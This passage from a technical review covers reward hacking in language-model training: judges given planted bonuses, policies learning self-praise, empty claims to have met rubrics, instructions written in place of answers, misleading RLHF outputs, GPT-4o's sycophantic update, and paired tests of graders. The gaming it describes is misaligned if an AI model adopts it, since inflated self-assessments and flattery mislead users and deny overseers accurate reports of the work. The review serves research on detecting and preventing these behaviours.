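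When there are many tasks, it matters how much training on one task changes behaviour on the others, which is called transfer. Suppose each task passes on a tenth of its effect to every other task. A strategy that applies to all of 100 tasks is then reinforced about 11 times as strongly as it would be by one task alone, while a phrase that works on only one task gets no reinforcement from the other 99. Diverse training can therefore make reasoning about reward dominant even when it is rare at the start. The result also holds in simulations where the tasks differ, provided that reasoning about reward scores better on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills.

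The model makes large assumptions. It sorts every answer into one of two kinds, adds up the transfer from different tasks, and doesn't let skill at the task itself improve the answers that reason about reward. A commenter objected that such reasoning might depend on local skill in every task, so learning both would bring little benefit. Another pointed out that specific motives may sometimes be easier to learn, because they make the best strategy for a task more obvious. Arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so wide transfer alone doesn't favour an interest in the grader.

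Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, replaces this sketch with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring why a trait becomes more or less common during training. They tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, but so is careful work on the task, and the prediction alone doesn't show which of the two a model will learn.

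Results from real models are mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the diversity of training tasks was responsible. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on different numbers of tasks.

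A developer can remove a reflex without getting honest work. Suppose the judge of the faulty proof deducts points for any verdict that comes without a check. The bare "this proof is valid" soon disappears, but the policy can either try a few values in the inequality or just claim that it did and that the inequality held. If the judge doesn't repeat the calculation, an invented check that sounds thorough is easier to produce than a real one and may score as well, which would again leave zero headroom above the new shortcut.

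## Training runs in which style or claims took the place of quality

In several published training runs, answers earned more and more reward for their style, or for claims about their own quality, while a second measure of quality levelled off or fell.

### Bonuses planted in a judge

An ordinary LLM judge has many biases at once, so when scores rise it is hard to know which feature caused the increase. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding one known bias at a time. A judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric, which gave a clean score between 0 and 1. A second copy of the same model checked for one feature, and any answer that had it received an extra half point. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the total and used the clean score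 as their measure of quality. Two of the researchers also marked answers from 24 points in training by hand, and their marks differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

The experiments tested four features: certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format. Each feature had one run on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with explicit instructions to follow, and one on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The runs lasted hundreds of steps, and one lasted 631. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The exceptions were a warm tone on VerInstruct and a rigid format on HealthBench, perhaps because those features are rare in answers to such prompts.

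The researchers dated the start of the exploitation to the first step with both a large average gap between the total and clean scores and a high share of top-scoring answers that had the feature. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the step that came up most often.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | What the answers came to include | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
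|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Polite, reassuring closings | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | Closings with "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | "Empower" and related words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | A fixed three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | A closing claim to have met the user's need | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
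| VerInstruct | Self-praise | A postscript on how well the answer complies | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer had the feature, divided by the odds that a bad answer did. It uses answers from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A warm tone was about equally common in good and bad answers. Self-praise was much more common in bad answers, so training that favoured good answers also discouraged self-praise, and the model took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it than to exploit a warm tone.

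This explanation fits the table fairly well, but there are only six runs and the order isn't perfect. The odds ratio also leaves out how common each feature was at the start, which should matter a lot if a model first learns the strategies it can reach most easily. The size of the bonus matters too. On HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 point moved the onset for the rewarded words from step 133 to step 70.

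Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The rewarded words, for example, went from 20% to 60% of HealthBench answers in 18 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the format's difficulty, because when they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format correctly only 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

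Self-praise, the feature that the model exploited last, did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. A bonus for tone or words removed most of that improvement, with scores of 43.2 and 44.4, and a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. On IFBench, a separate test of following instructions, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct raised that score to 33.3 without a bonus but lowered it to 23.7 with a bonus for self-praise. Yet on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bonus 8.5, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the wrong model.

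A phrase can also spread when nobody deliberately rewards it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions in simulated workplaces, where an honest answer often meant admitting bad news. To help label pairs of answers, they used a lie detector, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained each policy on about 220,000 of its own answers.

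The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, came to open nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However". One answer disclosed that a factory employed children under 14, then added that there was a maintenance plan for the next week. GPT-4o, used as a judge independent of the reward model, identified similar but milder patterns in the Llama models' answers, such as closing with an offer of more information.

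Many of the answers that began with "Unfortunately" were truthful, so the word didn't replace honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut that earns high reward whatever the content. But the word may also have spread because answers that admit bad news naturally begin that way, and training favoured such answers. Scoring the same answers with and without the word would help distinguish the two explanations.

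### Credit for content that isn't there

Real graders also make mistakes about substance, and a policy can learn to produce answers that trigger them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each grader marked answers item by item against a rubric for the prompt. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on either medical or science questions for about 475 steps. A panel of three strong judges marked the answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the policy before this training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items, and the weak grader on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

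With the weak grader, the training score rose until the end of the run, but the panel's score did not, and neither did the score on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The table shows the scores for the medical runs, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Step | Weak grader: panel's score | Weak grader: HealthBench | Strong grader: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
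| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, it kept rising until step 350 and then stayed about level.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items for which the policy had just started to get credit and measured the share of this new credit, weighted by the items' importance, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in medicine, so the problem wasn't confined to a small model. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. Some of that rejected credit may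 have been correct, because GPT-OSS-120B matched the marks of human experts about as well as the panel members did.

The researchers had language models sort 53,447 of these false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but too vague. For the faulty proof, an item might require the answer to identify the false inequality and give a value for which it fails. A grader would make the first kind of mistake if it gave full credit to an answer that identified the inequality but left out the value.

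The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered the same kinds of mistakes more often, not new kinds.

The most blatant cases of false credit were answers that claimed to meet the rubric when they didn't. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In one version, before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate answers from a larger teacher model, which had the rubric and instructions to maximise its score. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. After 600 steps, the model wrote that the derivation had been presented, that the text was "at least 7000 words long" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The answer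 received full marks, although it didn't contain the derivation. A model with different training before reinforcement learning wrote out actual formulas and received 0.648.

A search for such claims flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers at step 600, or 75.2%. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content requirement. The average score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.8297 to 0.4224, an average loss of 0.54 for each flagged answer. The overall average fell further, to 0.4040, when the researchers also removed credit where the quotation was missing, contained only a heading or merely asked for an answer.

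In 41.2% of the groups at step 600, all eight answers to the prompt had originally received full rubric credit, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could separate them.

The claims probably worked because the judge had to mark all the items true or false at once, without explanations. An answer that repeats the requirements and says it has met them gives such a judge an easy match for each item. If the judge has to quote the derivation, it has to look for one.

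The regrading is an imperfect measure of quality because it used the same judge, and a stricter prompt may also take points from good answers. The comparison model, which started from a different kind of imitation, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the search flagged just 1.7% of its answers, so its score could hardly have fallen much.

A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also found a much smaller difference between the two training methods. In the paper's main comparison, it graded every answer to a separate set of questions under similar strict rules. It gave the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method that had produced the empty claims 0.815, and the one trained with the other method 0.829. *OPD Before RL* doesn't give the size of the model whose answers it regraded at step 600, so we can't tell whether the 7-billion-parameter models made fewer empty claims or GPT-4o-mini missed more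 of them.

In another run, the researchers asked the teacher for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. The trained model then found a different shortcut, which was to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer. When a user asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that one should "Discuss the performance implications" and "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, 42.6% of answers contained at least five such instructions. Regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. (Some of the flagged answers may have been good ones, since a user who asks for a procedure wants instructions.)

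### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can favour a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks for this problem in the medical run with the strong grader. Three frontier models compared answers from the trained policy with answers from the original one. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

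| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics encouraged this by putting 90.2% of the weight on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% on avoiding faults such as false statements. A rubric can easily list what belongs in an answer about a disease, but not everything that could be wrong with one. During training, the share of required content in the answers rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while success at avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers had one of the largest gains, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add them without knowing anything about the patient's problem.

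Longer answers also contained more false claims, though the model had not necessarily become less accurate. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers with more of the required content contained more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share of incorrect claims was no higher. A user may still be worse off with ten errors in a long answer than with four in a short one.

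The judges' preference for the original model depends partly on their instructions. The researchers told them to focus especially on factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. A user who wanted thorough coverage might judge the answers differently. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. The overall rating there fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

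Better grading reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In an evaluation across all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Each run used only one random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Approval from people

The concern that training would teach models to impress their graders was first about human graders. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on people. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model of human preferences.) They trained a version of Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a version of Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. One of two reward models graded the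 question-answering model. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. Training raised the share of answers they accepted by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for questions and 14.3 points for programs, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With one of the reward models, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the checks people tended to make.

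Many later papers cited this as evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. But researchers who tried to build on the code found that it cut each story to 482 tokens during training, although the passages averaged about 5,000. In most cases, the model lacked the information it needed to find the right answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The researchers' own copies of the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

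When the critics gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and switched to a newer policy that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose along with reward. They then cut the context again but kept the other changes. Accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as reward rose, so the missing context alone can't explain the original result. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people.

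The paper's first author replied that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. He also said that hiding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. He still considers the deception unintended, but accepts that where to draw the line is debatable. The human results still show that these models became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when the policy and the grader both have the information they need.

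In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

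OpenAI had tested the model before release. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI didn't publish the training length or any scores from during training, and it based its explanation of the cause on judgment rather than a controlled experiment.

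### Whether style rose before quality

The earlier theory suggests that style should rise first and quality later, if at all. The best data on this come from the medical runs with rubrics. In the run with the strong grader, style and quality rose together, as measured by answer length and HealthBench score. HealthBench answers grew from 2,067 characters to a peak of 3,470, while the score rose from 0.212 to a peak of 0.314. By step 125, length had made 56% of its eventual gain and the score 62%.

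But a HealthBench score is itself based on rubrics, which tend to reward longer answers. Judges without a rubric rated the longer final answers slightly worse overall than the original ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives exact ratings only for the start and end of training, so they don't show whether quality improved at first.

With the weak grader, the panel's score rose for about 250 steps and then levelled off, while false credits kept accumulating and made up a growing share of the new credit. The initial false share of 39% in medicine doesn't show that the policy was already exploiting the grader. Even an unchanged policy would get credit for some new items because its answers vary, and the grader would be wrong about some of those. The later rise to 65% is better evidence of learning.

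The experiments with planted bonuses show precisely when each shortcut took hold, but not when quality changed. Onset was the point at which the gap between the two scores and the use of the feature were both large enough, whether or not the clean score was still rising. After onset, the clean score levelled off or fell. The self-praise runs may have differed from the others, with quality rising first and style replacing it later. In the HealthBench run, self-praise took hold at step 460. If that run had improved until then like the one without a bonus, its final score of 36.1 means that it lost everything it had gained and more. The published benchmark scores cover only the finished models, so they can't confirm this.

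In *OPD Before RL*, empty claims became more common as reinforcement learning went on. They may have started earlier, in the teacher's answers that the model imitated. The regraded scores at steps 600 and 896 show how much of the reward was unearned by then, but not whether the model had first become better at science. The results on "Unfortunately" come from finished models, and the study with human graders compares only the models before and after training, so neither shows whether real improvement came before the shortcuts.

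None of these six cases shows style rising first and quality catching up later. The closest example is still the Qwen mathematics model that first wrote more code, then moved to more accurate answers in prose. But people mostly study or report a run as reward hacking because it ended badly. If a model picked up a few stock phrases early and then learned to do the task, the run would probably have looked like a success, and nobody would have had much reason to check when the phrases appeared.

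## Testing the grader and the answers

Developers want to know whether a grader favors style before they use it in training. Ordinary scores don't show whether the grader is rewarding style or substance, because good answers are often well presented too. In a paired test, the researcher rewrites an answer in another style without changing its substance, then adds errors to the substance without changing the style, and compares how much each edit changes the score.

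*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. The correct version, which said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. When the wrong version also ended with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, higher than the correct version.

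### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer takes the proof with the false inequality and a repaired version of it, and writes each in both plain and polished prose. Two graders, one that checks the argument and one that is superficial, mark the four texts out of 10.

| Proof | Prose | Careful grader | Superficial grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Plain | 7 | 5 |
| Sound | Polished | 9 | 9 |
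| Flawed | Plain | 2 | 3 |
| Flawed | Polished | 2 | 8 |

Write $S$ for the mark of the sound proof and $F$ for the mark of the flawed one, with a subscript of 1 for polished prose and 0 for plain. Then

$$\text{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_1 - S_0) + (F_1 - F_0)\big]$$

$$\text{substance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_0 - F_0) + (S_1 - F_1)\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (S_1 - S_0) - (F_1 - F_0)$$

For the careful grader, the effect of style is 1 point, the effect of substance is 6 and the interaction is +2. For the superficial grader, they are 4.5, 1.5 and −1.

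The careful grader gives credit for polish only when the proof is sound, so its style effect isn't a fault. The superficial grader adds 4 points for polish to the sound proof and 5 to the flawed one, so polish partly hides the error.

The style effect minus the substance effect equals $F_1 - S_0$, so a polished flawed proof outscores a plain sound one exactly when the style effect is larger. Here the style effect is 8 points and the substance effect is 5.

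The gap between the two polished texts matters most for training. Once a policy has learned to polish everything, this gap is all the reward it can still gain by getting the proof right. It is 7 points with the careful grader and 1 point with the superficial one. A developer who tested the superficial grader only on plain prose would see a gap of 2 points and expect twice the gain that is actually available.

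A real test needs many proofs and many kinds of error, since a single set of four marks could be a fluke. It also needs both kinds of edit, because a grader that gives every text a 6 shows no style effect but can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, for example by adding a grand vision or more confidence. Others changed the substance by removing support while staying persuasive, introducing a logical flaw, or adding real content. LLM judges gave the better idea a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs that differed in substance, though ties counted as failures, so this isn't necessarily as bad as guessing. When a strong idea in plain prose was paired with a weak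 one in persuasive prose, the strong idea scored higher 55.4% of the time.

The researchers then added a module that identifies each text's style and warns the judge not to reward it. The two success rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, but the measure of style sensitivity only fell from 0.566 to 0.501, so that measure alone shows little of the improvement. It averages the absolute difference between the scores of a restyled text and a neutral paraphrase, so random variation in a judge's scores raises it too.

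A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B was highly consistent from run to run, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Length was almost uncorrelated with the verdicts for all 21 judges. This is encouraging, but a paired test would provide stronger evidence, because if longer answers tend to be better, a judge that unfairly penalises length could also show no correlation.

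### A judge of philosophical critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, shows how much work it can take to interpret such a result. The project concerns fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where no program can check an answer. Its dataset, LMCA, pairs critiques of arguments with ratings from human experts. The researchers wanted Qwen 3.6-27B, an open language model, to predict those ratings.

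The model gives its rating without writing out its reasoning. The prompt asks for a digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers average the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. In training, they rewarded the model for putting probability on digits close to the expert's rating, so they penalized small errors less than large ones. They ran the experiment on five different splits of the data into training and test sets. In all five, the model made fewer errors in ranking the test critiques, which closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that reasoned before rating.

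Most of the gain came from weak critiques, many of them written by language models. The table shows the worthless critiques from one test set, those that experts rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Author of worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored at least 0.9 before training | Scored at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
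| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages before training correspond to about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human-written ones. The untrained judge overrated critiques in both groups, so a bias toward the style of language models could explain only the difference between them. After training, the judge could have avoided giving worthless critiques high scores by scoring everything lower, but that wouldn't have improved its rankings.

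The untrained judge may have taken fluency or confidence as a sign of quality, which would explain the difference. The way the researchers chose the critiques may also have contributed. They filtered the model-written ones with judge models before adding them to the dataset, so the worthless ones that remained were more likely to be the kind that judges overrate. If 10% of worthless critiques from either source would fool Qwen before filtering, the filter would have had to keep the misleading ones nearly four times as often as the rest to raise that share to 29% among the model-written ones. The researchers describe the selection as fairly weak, and they didn't use Qwen to make it. Selection may therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

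The researchers tested the judge on rewritten critiques to check whether it had merely learned to recognise certain wording. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one, so memorised phrases can't explain the improvement.

The results for Mandarin translations were less clear, since the trained judge did worse in two of the five divisions. The researchers suspected they had stopped training too early. In a follow-up on one division, they trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three. The error on Mandarin critiques was 0.098 before training, 0.084 after three passes and 0.055 after twelve. But in that division, three passes had already helped with Mandarin, so the follow-up doesn't show that longer training would help in the two divisions where the judge did worse.

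A judge's ratings may still depend on style even if they stay the same after a paraphrase, because the rewritten critique can be as fluent and confident as the original and may keep its length and structure. The untrained judge's ratings hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the critiques, yet it gave top marks to 29% of the worthless ones written by models. A stricter test would be to rewrite good critiques clumsily and worthless ones elegantly, or to change one step in a good critique so that it no longer works.

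### RM-Bench and its newer scores

*RM-Bench* applies the paired test to reward models on a large scale. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For code and mathematics, the researchers sampled the model repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong answer. Each answer comes in three styles: a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown headings, lists and bold.

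Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the "easy" comparisons, matches its style in the "normal" ones, and is less elaborate in the "hard" ones. Guessing would score 50% on all of them.

In 2024, the reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored below chance on the hard comparisons. It chose the right answer in only 28.4% of the hard mathematics comparisons. Its successors do much better, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

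| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The developers attribute the improvement to their training data, 26 million preference pairs that people and language models selected together. The last model in the table also learned from rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

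In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on a standard preference dataset. It showed the old weakness again, scoring 42.4 on the hard comparisons. They then reweighted the training pairs according to each pair's estimated effect on the *RM-Bench* results. The hard score rose to 56.6, but the easy score fell from 87.6 to 73.6 and the overall score hardly changed. A reward model's hard score can therefore rise because it rewards elaborate answers less, even if it is no better at finding errors.

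Prompted judges are harder to rank. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an average of 72.5 for a 2024 version of GPT-4o and 76.1 for their own judge, which lists the differences between two answers before choosing. Their comparison includes no prompted judge newer than 2024 and leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the best of which average 92.8 and 96.0.

A high benchmark score is evidence of robustness only to the styles that the benchmark varies. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalise right answers for hedging. *RM-Bench* can't detect that bias because it varies length and Markdown but not confidence. It also can't detect a bias that a correction has shifted to another feature it doesn't vary.

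It is also uncertain how well the benchmark predicts training results. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' scores on the benchmark with the performance of policies trained against them and found a correlation of 0.55. That is better than the 0.21 for the older RewardBench, but with only four reward models the result could be due to chance.

### When a rewrite changes the content

Changing an answer's style can accidentally change its substance. A language model that polishes a proof may repair a step or leave out a condition. Removing "I think" from an answer changes what it claims, and a longer version usually contains more information.

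This affects *RM-Bench* too. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, because GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising. A hard comparison may therefore pair a correct answer of 40 tokens with a 406-token answer that contains a factual error. The correct answer should still score higher, but a grader that scores the longer one higher may be rewarding its extra information as well as its style.

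Researchers can reduce the problem by listing the claims in both versions and discarding pairs whose claims differ. A neutral paraphrase helps show how much rewriting alone changes the score. Researchers can also polish plain texts and simplify polished ones. If a language model tends to improve whatever it rewrites, scores will rise in both directions, whereas a pure style effect will raise them in one and lower them in the other.

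### Style controls on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards can't edit the answers, because people vote on whatever the models write. They estimate the effect of style statistically instead. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method for Chatbot Arena. The usual ranking gives each model a strength $\beta$, chosen to fit the votes. Style control adds a term for differences in style:

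$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

The four $z$ terms are the normalised differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each $\gamma$ measures how strongly the corresponding feature influences votes, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a probability, as in a reward model.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. One extra unit of length on the normalised scale would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

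The coefficients depend on which features the regression includes. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The regression likewise attributes the influence of an unmeasured style to another feature or to the model's strength.

Tone was one such style. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the regression accounted for tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have been clearer that its entry was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

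Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a style control for a rival leaderboard. But a regression on votes can overcorrect. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and better, and the regression may attribute part of that improvement to length. The formula also has no interaction term, so it estimates how much polish helps on average, but not whether polish helps wrong answers as much as right ones.

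### Tracking independent scores during training

A grader that passes a paired test before training can still fail later, because the policy starts to write answers that the test didn't cover. Developers therefore need an independent score that they don't use in training, so they can track the gap between it and the proxy reward.

Some widening of the gap between the proxy reward and the independent score is normal, because training favours answers that the grader overrates. Suppose the proxy reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the independent score rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The gap has grown by 0.05, but the answers are still getting better. If the proxy reward then reaches 0.90 while the independent score stays at 0.65, the developer has reason to stop the run and read the highest-scoring answers.

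Wang and colleagues knew which feature to watch for in their experiments with planted bonuses. Because that feature isn't known in advance in an ordinary run, they also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking begins.

Using a judge from another model family is the cheapest way to get an independent score, but that judge may share the training grader's biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's LLM judge gives higher scores to some of the habits their bonuses reinforced, which would explain why it scored a self-praising model above the one trained without a bonus.

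A judge chosen for its agreement with human preferences may be poor at noticing errors. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 matched human preferences about equally often on MT-Bench (83% and 85%), but scored 67% and 96% on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness.

Developers can test a policy on tasks with checkable outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's taste. For example, they can set aside proofs with known errors and record how often the policy finds the faulty step. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment, so a rising win rate with such judges can't replace these checks. But checkable tasks cover only part of what models do, and a policy may work carefully on them while relying on style elsewhere.

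Experts can judge the remaining tasks, preferably without knowing which answer came from the later stage of training, but their time is expensive. If they prefer the later answers 60% of the time, reliably distinguishing this from an even split takes about 200 comparisons, or roughly 30 hours at ten minutes each. A 55% preference takes about 800 comparisons.

Style can sway experts too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and LLM judges, and found that factual errors lowered an answer's rating less than being too short or having grammatical mistakes. Removing the formatting, allowing more time and asking experts to point to the error before they grade the answer may help.

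Developers can also look for templates without a second grader. They can count how many unrelated prompts get answers containing the same phrase, such as a run of five words, and compare that count with the one at the start of training. A closing sentence that spreads from 1% of prompts to 40% is unlikely to be what all those users needed. Developers can also measure variety more broadly by checking whether answers to different prompts are becoming more alike in structure.

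A drop in variety doesn't prove reward hacking. The small models that Zhao and colleagues pretrained settled on a single format while their accuracy was rising fastest. To find out whether the training grader rewards a template itself, the developer can delete the template from a sample of answers and have the grader and the experts score them again. Other researchers have regraded answers in a similar way, by requiring quoted evidence. If the grader's scores fall and the experts' don't, the grader has been rewarding the template.

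## Testing what the trained model has learned

The model's verdict on the faulty proof could come from a style reflex, from pursuit of the grader's approval or from work on the task. One verdict isn't enough to tell which, but changing part of the prompt and seeing whether the verdict changes can sometimes reveal the source.

For example, a researcher could replace the false inequality with a true one and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. The user could mention that confident assurances are annoying. Or the user could ask only for the number of the first step that fails, because the reply will be read by a program that headings or a closing verdict would break.

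| Change to the prompt | Style reflex | Pursuit of approval | Work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true inequality replaces the false one | Gives the same confident verdict | Changes its verdict if it expects the grader to check | Changes its verdict |
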